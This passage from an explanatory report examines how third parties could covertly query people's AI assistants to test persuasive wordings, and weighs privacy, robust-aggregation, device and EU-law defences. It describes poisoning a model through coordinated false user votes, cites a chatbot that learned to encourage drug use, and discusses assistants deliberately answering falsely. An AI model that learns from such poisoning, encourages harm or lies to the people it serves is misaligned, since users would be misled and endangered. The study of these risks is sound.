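The same limit applies when a third party studies a model instead of questioning assistants. Suri and Evans state that differential privacy does not mitigate distribution inference, because it hides what each record contributes, while the attacker wants to learn a property of the population the records came from. They add that most differentially private methods aim to make aggregate statistics as accurate as the privacy guarantee allows.

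Suri and colleagues tested this with their attack, which uses comparison models to infer the share of women in the census data used to train an income model. The table gives averages over several shares, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training of the target model | Target's accuracy on its own task | Attack using ordinary comparison models | Attack using comparison models trained with the same noise |
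|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 77.9% | 82.5% | |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

Much of the noise's apparent protection came from a mismatch between the noisy target and the attacker's own models, which were trained without noise. When the attacker trained its models with the same noise, the attack became more accurate than it had been against an unprotected target. An attacker could realistically do this, because organizations that release such models often publish their privacy settings.

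The result is less clear when measured in records. The adapted attack was worth 2.9 records at ε = 1.0 and 4.8 at ε = 0.12, compared with 4.2 without noise. Neither measure shows that a stricter setting reliably hides the share of women.

### Small groups and large ones

Differential privacy extends to groups, but the protection weakens as the group grows. A method that gives one person a guarantee of ε gives a group of k people a guarantee of kε. At ε = 0.1, including a family of four changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.5. For 40 nurses, that limit rises to about 55, and for a town's 10,000 workers it is too large to offer any meaningful protection.

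A trusted party could add enough noise to give all 10,000 workers, as a group, the protection that ε = 1 gives one person. The noise in the count would then typically be about 14,000, although the true count can't exceed 10,000.

Noise on individual answers still makes small groups harder to survey. Suppose the employer questioned every worker's assistant using randomized response at ε = 1. Its estimate for all 10,000 workers would typically be off by one percentage point. For the town's 40 nurses, it would be off by about 15 points, and for the five nurses on one ward, by more than 40. The employer could no longer single out the ward, but it would learn that about 30% of all the workers would accept a pay cut.

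### Hiding a property of the population

Some researchers have built privacy guarantees for the population itself. In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) consider a data owner who wants to publish some statistics while hiding a property of the whole dataset, such as a hospital's mortality rate. They cover both secrets about the particular dataset and secrets about the population it came from. Their definitions build on Pufferfish, a framework in which the data owner specifies which facts to protect.

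Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a more general definition that requires fewer assumptions about the data. They give the example of Lebanon, which has held no national census since 1932 because the balance between its religious groups is so sensitive. Distribution privacy would let an agency publish other figures while hiding that balance. For a pair of possible populations θ₁ and θ₂ that an observer must not be able to tell apart, it requires

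Pr[M(data) ∈ S | θ₁] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) ∈ S | θ₂] + δ

M is the method that produces the published result. The formula resembles ordinary differential privacy, but it compares two whole populations instead of two datasets that differ by one person.

Chen and Ohrimenko tested their methods on US census records from 1994. They published five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age, number of women and average working hours, while trying to hide whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. Without protection, an attack identified the correct percentage 75% of the time. With their methods at ε = 0.1, the attack did little better than chance.

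However, the statistics became less accurate. The table shows the combined error across all five. For scale, the number of women can only range from 0 to 100.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every statistic | 177 | 35 | 7 |
| Noise only where the statistics vary with income | 70 | 13 | 1 |
| Ordinary differential privacy for the whole group | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |

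The second method works better because it adds noise only along the pattern in which the statistics change with the share of high earners, and because it counts natural variation in the data as part of the noise. Its error at ε = 0.2 would still ruin most of the published figures, and the ε = 0.1 setting that stopped the attack requires even more noise.

These methods also require someone to name the secret in advance and model how the published figures depend on it. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that an expert can do this, but acknowledge that it may be difficult in practice. Suri and colleagues note that the methods protect published statistics but don't extend to machine learning models.

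Differential privacy fits the persuasion scenario badly, because the third party asks directly for the fact that needs hiding, which is the gap between the two wordings. With 39,000 answers per wording, a one-point gap amounts to 390 yeses. To hide that gap at ε = 1, a trusted party would have to add noise of about 550 to a count, compared with 1.4 to hide one person's answer. The result would be nearly useless for choosing between A and B. Anyone who wanted to keep the third party from making that choice could simply refuse to pass on its question.

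## Robust aggregation

An assistant could answer a third party's question falsely instead of refusing it. Designers of federated systems treat false answers as an attack, because broken phones, hacked phones and fake accounts can all send wrong values. They call an input Byzantine if it could be anything, including a value that several attackers have agreed on. Robust aggregation limits how much such inputs can change the result.

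Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one bad input can make any weighted average, including a plain one, take any value. For example, if six assistants return scores that add up to 3, a seventh can force the average to 0 by sending −3. Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 would prevent this, but a few false zeros could still lower the average a lot.

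### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose a campaign asks seven assistants how likely their users are to respond favorably to a message. Five answer honestly, with 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and two send zeros in protest. The average is 0.36, so the campaign might drop a message that would work on about half its readers.

The median is the middle value after sorting, which here is 0.49. If fewer than half of the inputs are false, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest ones. When each device sends a list of numbers, such as a model update, the server can take the median at each position in the list. This is the coordinate-wise median:

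gₖ = median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₘₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the k-th number from device i, and m is the number of devices.

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it, again for each position separately, as

(1 / ((1 − 2β)m)) Σ x

where β is the fraction dropped from each end and the sum covers the values that remain. Dropping two scores from each end of the example leaves 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, which average 0.49.

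Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one whole input instead of combining them. The server decides how many false inputs, f, it wants to withstand among n. It then scores each input by its squared distances to its nearest neighbors and picks the input with the lowest score:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 inputs closest to xᵢ

The score includes only distances to near neighbors. If it included every distance, some attackers could send extreme values to shift the center of the whole set, and another could send that center and be selected. In the example, each value is compared with its three nearest neighbors. The two zeros score about 0.47, while 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 tie for the lowest score at 0.0006, and Krum picks the one from the lowest-numbered device.

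| Rule | Result in the example | False inputs it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.36 | None, if values have no limits |
| Median | 0.49 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 0.49 | Up to the fraction dropped from each end, which must be below half |
| Krum | 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51 | f, if 2f + 2 < n (two of seven, or 498 of 1,000) |

The guarantees weaken well before these limits. For a slight variant of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound on the squared error that is proportional to 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 1,000 inputs, this factor is 6.75 if 100 are false and 153 if 490 are.

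### When the aggregator is the persuader

All three rules protect the aggregator from dishonest devices. In the example, the aggregator is a campaign that wants to persuade people, and the dishonest devices belong to people who object. The median lets the campaign recover the answer that the objectors tried to hide.

Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, describe earlier protests of this kind as obfuscation, which means adding plausible noise to data to make it harder to exploit. Their examples include TrackMeNot, which sends fake search requests, AdNauseam, which clicks every advertisement, and Go Rando, which picks a user's emotional reactions on Facebook at random. According to an earlier paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, obfuscation can succeed merely by making bad data slower or more expensive to separate from good. Howe, in *Surveillance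 Countermeasures*, adds that a service may be able to filter out one person's fake requests, but that it would be much harder to do this for tens of thousands of people.

Robust aggregation makes that separation easy when honest scores lie close together, as in the example. Real users differ much more. If honest scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two sevenths of all answers were false zeros, the average would fall from 0.50 to 0.36, but the median would fall further, to 0.30.

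The rules are also of little use for yes-or-no answers, because a false no is identical to an honest one. The median of such answers only shows the more common answer, so it could not distinguish a wording that 60% of people like from one that 70% like. A trimmed mean would discard as many yeses as noes.

In the running example, where wording B leads wording A by one point, the effect of a protest depends mainly on coordination. If a fifth of the assistants answered by flipping a coin, their answers would act like the noise in randomized response, and the third party could compensate by collecting about 61,000 answers per wording instead of 39,000. But if 1% of the assistants always said yes to A and no to B, they would erase B's lead, and if 2% did, A would appear to lead by a point.

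### How large a protest has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study coordinated protests in which a group of users agrees to change its data in a particular way so that a company's model learns something the group wants. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that can achieve a given level of success.

The researchers tested this on a model that predicts freelancers' skills from their résumés. Members of the group inserted a rare formatting symbol into their résumés to try to make the model associate it with a chosen skill. When members could change both the text and the skill label, they succeeded with less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had that label, which was 1% to 5% of all the data.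 Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

Such small groups succeed because almost nobody else uses the symbol, so no other data contradict them. A protest against a slogan is harder because every honest assistant answers the same question. The protesters above could win with 1% or 2% only because the real gap was small. If B had led by ten points, they would have needed about 9%.

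Members of a collective would also need to know which wording to oppose, but each assistant sees only one. Members who guessed differently would cancel one another out. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that this kind of noise affects whether a collective succeeds, and suggests that organizers may sometimes do better by coordinating a small group well than by recruiting more people. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that real movements usually consist of several groups with different sizes and strategies.

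People may also prefer to let others do the work. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs c, a successful collective gives each member a benefit S, and everyone else gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

If a protest spoils a campaign's test, everyone who would have received the tuned leaflet benefits equally, so γ is close to 1 and almost no benefit would justify the effort of joining. Assistants could change this by protesting automatically, with very little effort from their users, but they would then have to decide which questions to answer falsely. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, lists dishonesty and data pollution among the objections to obfuscation that the book tries to answer. An assistant that lied to everyone would also spoil its provider's count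 of failed bookings, even though that count helps users.

### Feedback that steers everyone's assistant

Filtering does protect users when the aggregator acts in their interest. For example, many providers train their models on users' ratings of responses, and a hotel chain could submit false ratings to make everyone's assistant recommend its hotels. Here the third party supplies signals instead of collecting them, and an honest provider has good reason to filter out the false ratings.

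*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied how much one ordinary user could influence a model using only prompts and votes. The user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. The researchers simulated such votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the result. With 200 false examples out of 2,000, a model chose false claims about invented animals or other fictional entities on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the method, up from 5%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that checked only such tests would have missed the problem.

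The number of false examples mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without any false examples, and 73% of the time when the researchers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to counteract consistent feedback on one subject, which resembles the case of the rare symbol in the résumés.

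The effect was weaker when the model answered in its own words. In most of these tests, it went back to its earlier answers about invented facts and fake news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were false, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But it wrote insecure code in 60% of responses after just 200 false examples, probably because it could already write such code and the examples only had to make it do so more often. The researchers did not test any filters, and commercial services may have safeguards that the open models lack.

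The simplest remedy would be to limit each user's influence. If a provider combined each person's votes on a subject into one score and then took the median across people, 200 votes from one account would count no more than a single vote. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a similar method, which estimates what each rater values and takes a coordinate-wise median across raters, so that a rater has little to gain by misreporting.

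An attacker could respond by opening more accounts, so the provider would also need to check that accounts belong to real people. The median would also fail on obscure subjects. If the only people who rate answers about a small hotel work there, they determine the median. A filter can't distinguish a hotel chain's employees from a collective of freelancers with a legitimate grievance, since both send coordinated, unusual data.

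### How well the rules hold up

*Fairis* (2026) notes that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that malicious inputs are outliers. Recent attacks get past these rules by sending harmful values close to the honest ones, which an attacker can do by knowing how much honest inputs vary.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values (−0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) and two false ones (−4 and −2). The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. If these were estimates of wording B's lead over wording A, the median would wrongly pick A, even though most of the values were honest. The honest values vary by more than the lead they measure, as they would in most comparisons between wordings.

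Attackers used to need coordination to exploit this. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which each compromised device works alone, using only its own data and the shared models that the server sends out. The table shows how much accuracy image classifiers lost when 20% of the devices were malicious. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring inputs.

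| Rule | Handwritten digits, points lost | Photos of objects and animals, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81 | 77 |
| Median | 12 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 |

The robust rules were much better than plain averaging on digits, but the trimmed mean lost more than half of its accuracy on photos. Only FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset, was consistently robust. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where trusted data exist, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of devices are malicious. They also point out that collecting trusted data conflicts with the federated learning principle that the server should hold no client data.

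A persuader has no such principle to uphold. It could test on real people to correct the errors its assistants share, and those tests would also give it trusted data, so it could easily build the most reliable filter. A test with a few hundred readers would be too small to detect a one-point gap, but it would detect a large protest.

Model updates are also harder to aggregate robustly because each one contains so many numbers. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can grow with the square root of how many numbers are in an update, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million numbers. A campaign that collects one score per assistant doesn't have this problem.

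### Honest people who look like outliers

A filter that rejects unusual inputs will also reject input from people with unusual views. Suppose eight of ten users would give a message a score of 0.6, and the other two, who belong to a religious minority that the message offends, would give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, but the median and a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores are both 0.6, so neither reflects the minority's objection.

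In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured this effect in 54,214 training runs on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. When every hospital counted equally, the median and similar rules gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In a study of heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the data. In two other datasets, it tended to be the larger institutions. The filters therefore work against those who differ from the rest, who aren't always the small groups.

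Federated learning usually weights hospitals by how much data they hold. One center had 53% of the skin images, so with this weighting it alone determined the weighted median. When that center was malicious, its attack lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points for rules that depended on these weights, compared with two to four points for rules that counted hospitals equally. A provider that weighted users by their number of votes would be similarly exposed to its most active voters. These results come from only a handful of hospitals and may not carry over in detail to thousands of phones.

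Some systems give more influence to clients that the current model serves badly, which makes those clients' updates larger. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can't tell from size alone whether a large update comes from such a client or from an attacker. The paper's filter uses a small trusted dataset to check whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of known categories, and it rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from badly served clients. In a test on sorting news articles, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients under the worst attack was 64% with this filter, 48% with Krum and 6% with a trimmed mean.

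Other remedies make honest inputs more alike before filtering. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing these defenses, includes several, such as averaging each input with its nearest neighbors. Another, called bucketing, averages small random groups of inputs and then filters the averages. People with unusual inputs then have some influence through their group. But one false input can spoil its group's average, so putting 1,000 devices into pairs reduces the number of false inputs a median can withstand from 499 to 249. Limiting the size of each input instead of rejecting it keeps everyone's input in the total, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that a common form of this gives biased results when honest data vary widely and there are many outliers.

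Ignoring a minority's ratings can occasionally protect that minority. In the experiments with simulated users described earlier, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans because 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. A median across users would have ignored their ratings, but it would also have ignored a 2% minority that objected to something harmful.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

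The server has to sort the inputs to take a median, and it has to measure the distance between every pair to run Krum. Secure aggregation prevents both because the server sees only the sum. In the example with seven assistants, the sum is 2.5 and the median is 0.49. Four zeros, one score of 0.5 and two of 1 would also add up to 2.5, but their median is 0, so the server can't distinguish the two cases using the sum alone.

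Range proofs partly resolve the conflict. Like Prio's checks, these cryptographic proofs let a server confirm that a hidden value lies within an allowed range, such as 0 to 1. For a model update, the equivalent is a norm bound, which limits the overall length of the list:

√(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) ≤ B

Here d is the number of values in the update and B is the limit. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, one false score can change the average by at most 0.001.

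Lies within the allowed range still get through, so the two zeros in the example would lower the average to 0.36. Attacks that imitate honest updates also pass norm bounds. Yin and colleagues note that even moderate false values from a few machines can do significant damage.

Another compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and then take the median of the group averages. With 1,000 assistants in 50 groups of 20, the server would see 50 averages and no individual answers. But if a false input can take any value, a single one can ruin a group's average, and 26 dishonest devices in 26 different groups could control the median. Range proofs would help, since a false score that must lie between 0 and 1 can shift the average of a group of 20 by at most 0.05. Smaller groups would contain the damage better but hide each person's answer less well.

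Two servers could also run the whole filter on hidden inputs, as they already do for simple sums. But sorting or comparing hidden values takes far more computing and communication than adding them, especially for long updates.

The conflict helps people who want to resist a persuader, because a third party that adopts secure aggregation to reassure users also gives up its easiest way of discarding protest answers. But an honest provider that adopts it for feedback would have more trouble stopping the hotel chain.

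## Limits on who may ask, what and how often

A device can also decide which questions its assistant answers, before there are any answers to mask, blur or filter. This addresses the persuasion problem better, because an unanswered question adds nothing to anyone's total. But the device has to distinguish probes from the ordinary requests that make an assistant useful.

| Control on the device | Effect on a test of wordings A and B | What gets around it |
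|---|---|---|
| Answering outsiders without personal data | The third party learns only what a generic model prefers | Ordinary tool calls, such as a choice of hotel |
| Asking the user's permission | The test is no longer covert, if people read the prompt | Approval by habit |
| A question budget | Fewer tests per year | A large pool of users |
| Refusing to predict the user's reaction | Direct questions fail | Indirect questions |
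| A log the user can read | None at the time, but evidence remains | Each log shows only one question |

### Answering without personal data

Under the simplest rule, an assistant would ignore its user's memory, files and fine-tuning whenever a third party writes the question. All 78,000 assistants in the running example would then answer as generic local models. The draft ban in section 6.4 of the Writing Assistance APIs would do something similar for browsers.

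This rule can't cover requests that come from the user. If Ana uses a wheelchair and asks her assistant to book a hotel, the assistant has to take that into account, and the travel service learns something about her from the choice. But the choice doesn't have to reveal how she responds to wording. A generic model could first reduce every hotel's description to the same list of facts, such as price, location and step-free access, and the personal model could then choose from the lists. Two descriptions of the same hotel would usually lead to the same choice, so the travel service could no longer use bookings to test its wording. It could still count how many guests need step-free access, and Ana would lose any detail the list left out.

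### Permission prompts

Users would learn about the test from a prompt such as "This shop wants to know how you would react to a slogan". Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises people to set clear limits for AI agents, avoid giving them permanent authorizations, and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

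However, permissions that expire mean more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, as they do with cookie banners. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) that the European Commission presented its plan to rewrite the cookie rules largely as a response to "consent fatigue". Websites can also wear people down by asking again after a refusal. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that EU governments want to make websites wait four months before doing so. A similar wait for assistants would stop a tool from repeating its question until the user gave in.

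Users can't stop a comparison by refusing individually. If a tool has a million users and 8% approve, the third party gets 80,000 answers, which is enough to compare two wordings reliably. People who approve may differ from those who refuse, but the third party can still choose a wording for everyone based on the approvers' answers.

### A question budget

The device could also limit how many outside questions its assistant answers, for example to one a month. This differs from a privacy budget, which limits how much the answers reveal about one person.

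A limit of one question per assistant per month would restrict small operators most. Without it, a tool maker with 10,000 users could test a new pair of wordings every day, or 365 pairs a year. Under the limit, it could test 12. With 5,000 answers per wording, it would pick the better one 84% of the time when the two differ by one percentage point. A company with a million users could still run 12 fully reliable comparisons from a single question per assistant.

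Like a privacy budget, the limit has to cover all askers together, so it also caps the total amount of testing. At one question a month, a million assistants would give 12 million answers a year, enough for about 150 reliable comparisons by all third parties combined. Askers would compete for these questions, and one that sent worthless questions early each month could shut out a health agency. Users could prevent this by choosing which askers may use their monthly question, but they would have to respond to yet another prompt.

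Deciding what counts as a question is harder. If every tool call counted toward the limit, an assistant would soon be unable to shop or make bookings, but a third party could put its tests into tool calls if they were exempt.

### Refusing to predict the user

An assistant could refuse any outside question about how its user would vote, bargain or react to a message. Unlike the false answers in the protest described earlier, refusals would not corrupt honest surveys. They would leave unanswered both the campaign's direct question about its slogan and the employer's question about a pay cut.

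The campaign could respond by asking the assistant to draft the user's reply to its letter, or to say which of two subject lines is clearer. These are normal tasks for an assistant, so a filter strict enough to block the probes would also block many harmless requests.

A refusal can also reveal the answer. If Ana's assistant said "no" when she wouldn't join a protest and refused to reply when she would, anyone who knew this could read the refusal as a yes. The assistant should therefore decide whether to refuse based only on the question, not on what it knows about the user.

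### Logs and monitoring across devices

A useful log would record who asked, what they asked, what the assistant replied and whether the reply drew on personal data. In its guidance, the AEPD expects organizations to know this much about their own agents. It asks them to identify which parts of a result depend on particular sources, inferences or memories, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* adds that they must document where the data go.

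But Ana's log would show only one question about one slogan, which could just as well come from a charity's small, open survey. Someone has to compare questions across many devices to tell a covert campaign from such a survey.

The assistant's provider is best placed to do this, but a full list of outside questions would show it which shops, clinics and campaigns each user deals with. Differential privacy could reduce this privacy risk. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a method from Google researchers that groups chatbot conversations, extracts keywords from the groups and has a language model summarize them, with a formal privacy guarantee throughout. A monitor could apply a similar method to outsiders' questions without collecting the answers.

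The campaign's size makes it easier to detect. Hiding one person takes noise of only about one or two in the count, so a question that reaches 39,000 devices still stands out clearly. The campaign could vary the rest of the question, but it has to keep the slogan nearly constant to know what it is testing.

The employer's survey of 40 nurses would be much harder to spot, since a monitor that could detect it might also be able to see individual nurses. The monitor would also raise many false alarms, because companies test wordings all the time. Whoever ran it would learn what every campaign and company wanted to know about the public, and that information would be valuable to a persuader. An independent body might be a safer operator than a provider that also sells advertising.

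### Systems that run only published queries

Google uses secure hardware, like that in its training system described earlier, to restrict which analyses anyone, including Google, can run on users' data. Van Overveldt and Ramage announced this system in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (March 2025). It permits only predefined computations that outsiders can inspect (InfoQ, *Google Enhances Data Privacy with Confidential Federated Analytics*, 2025).

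In outline, it works as follows:

1. The device encrypts its data and approves certain programs to process them.
2. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
3. The programs process the data and add noise to the totals.
4. The analyst receives the noisy totals.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) describes how Google uses this technology to study generative AI features on people's devices. The processing now includes a language model, which can sort summaries or transcripts into categories before the system counts them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account.

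sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a set of notes on Google's post, lists four things that outsiders can check. The key service's code matches a published version, and the service runs in hardware that Google can't look into. The processing programs also match published code and run in such hardware. Finally, the signatures that authorize decryption are public.

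According to slides by Tandon (2026), the system runs a four-billion-parameter model on up to about 100,000 inputs per batch and guarantees ε = 1 per user when discovering categories. One batch could therefore hold all 78,000 answers about wordings A and B, and the noise would barely affect the comparison.

Some legitimate questions are also similar to ones a persuader would ask. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* suggests asking whether people ignore a suggested reply because it is correct but socially awkward. Google would use a count of the answers to improve its suggestions, but a campaign could use the same kind of count to write more persuasive slogans.

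Publication would still help against covert probing if someone read the public record, because outsiders could then object to a query before many devices had answered it. The record would have to include the question and the asker's name as well as the code, because a program that counts yeses is the same whether the question concerns a vaccine leaflet or a misleading offer.

### Proving that a policy was followed

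Cryptography can provide similar evidence. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), in *PoCoFL*, propose a framework in which the members of a federation agree on policies and then prove that they followed them. A policy is a yes-or-no test that a computer can run:

Pred(x, w) = 1

Here x is public information, such as the round number and the current model, and w is private information, such as a client's data. The client first commits to its private data, which hides the data but prevents the client from changing them later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the test outputs 1 without revealing w. In the paper's example, a hospital proves that its update reaches an agreed quality level on its own patients' data.

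The aggregator accepts only contributions with valid proofs. It then proves that it counted every recorded contribution exactly once and combined them by the agreed rule. An auditor can repeat these checks later without seeing any private data.

For assistants, a policy could require each total to include at least 1,000 participants. Policies can also refer to information that a client keeps between rounds, so a device might prove that it has some of its question budget left.

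A client's proof covers the data it committed to, but those data may be false. An aggregator can also leave out a contribution before recording it, unless another mechanism, such as a public log, prevents this. The security analysis assumes that dishonest clients and a dishonest server don't work together.

For the persuasion scenario, the main limit is that the test can examine only the data, models and messages in the protocol, not what the campaign plans to do with the result. A campaign could prove that it counted 78,000 answers correctly and protected every user's privacy, then print wording B the next day. The proof would even help the campaign by confirming that its totals were right. George and colleagues say that the framework doesn't choose a federation's rules and that a proof alone doesn't make a deployment lawful.

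### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The law can consider purposes and effects, which a proof can't. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
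3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A campaign that chose wording B through covert probes would probably not meet the ban's conditions. The ban concerns techniques that impair the decisions of the people they influence, but the hidden test ran on other people's devices. An honest slogan that wins over one more person in a hundred looks like lawful persuasion, which the guidelines exclude from the ban. They describe appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to decide.

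The harm threshold is also poorly suited to small effects on many people. The guidelines consider how many people are affected, but they still require a material and significant effect on individuals in each case. They mainly list physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a slightly swayed vote is not clearly any of these. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm.

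The ban is more likely to apply when tuning produces a harmful system. It doesn't require intent, and according to the guidelines, an AI system can learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback. If a real chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the few users who rewarded it, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, its provider could break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it would not cover users who are merely easily led.

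Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites their severity as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Two further bans took effect on December 2, 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

EU consumer law has a lower threshold. A commercial practice can be unlawful if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they otherwise wouldn't, and even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. This could cover a shop whose tuned offer misled its customers, but not a political campaign.

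### Reading information from a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners, requires a user's informed consent before anyone stores information on the user's device or gains access to information already there. The exceptions cover transmitting a communication and providing a service that the user has explicitly requested. The article protects all information, whether or not it is personal.

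The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, interpreted the article broadly in its Guidelines 2/2023, finalized in 2024. The Board considers that a website gains access to stored information if its code has the device process something locally and then sends the result to a server. A script that queried a personal model and sent back its answer would closely fit this description, so the third party would need consent even if it kept only a total.

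The article is less clearly relevant when the assistant's memory is stored on the provider's servers, since the third party might then not read anything from the device. It also does not forbid any particular question once the user has clicked "accept".

Enforcement is also uncertain, as the trackers on chatbot sites show. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that Oliveira and colleagues found 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after users rejected cookies. Some of those services may be necessary, so the figure doesn't measure how many broke the law. The researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities, and the AEPD asked for a review at EU level. Del Castillo (2026), in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos*, reports that European authorities were examining the findings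 by late September. A decision on trackers could show how strictly regulators apply Article 5(3) to assistants, but it would not settle the legal status of probes.

The EU may change these rules through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would move the rules for personal data on devices into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. EDRi objected that this would create two overlapping sets of rules with an unclear boundary.

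National governments agreed on a different version on October 21, 2026. According to Rijo, they deleted the two articles that would have made this move and listed six purposes for which cookies would need no consent. One is measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading. A website could perhaps use that exemption to count clicks on two wordings, but the exemption would be hard to apply to an assistant's prediction about its user.

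One of the deleted articles would have required websites to obey a consent signal sent by the browser. This was the closest legal equivalent to a limit across all askers, because a person could have refused every site at once.

None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate with the governments. Article 5(3) therefore still applied unchanged in December 2026.

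### Why anonymous totals escape the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous information, including anonymous statistics. If nobody can connect the 30% figure to any particular worker, the GDPR doesn't stop the employer from keeping it, selling it or using it in pay talks. The GDPR would apply to the 100% figure for the five nurses, because that figure isn't truly anonymous.

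Ana's assistant still handles personal data before the total is computed, when it works out whether she would accept a pay cut, and whoever is responsible for that step needs a legal basis. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the GDPR also requires fairness, which rules out unexpected or misleading uses of personal data.

Blanco and Enebral (2026), in *The Supreme Court defines the scope of ‘processing’*, report that Spain's Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that merely requesting personal data counts as processing them. A probe about Ana could then fall under the GDPR even if her assistant refused to answer. It is less clear whether the GDPR would apply if the third party used secure aggregation and requested only a total.

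The Omnibus could also affect this boundary. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, while Rijo describes their definition as relative. Under a relative definition, the same record can be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for one that can't. A third party that received individual answers without names might then argue that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

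### The closest US rules

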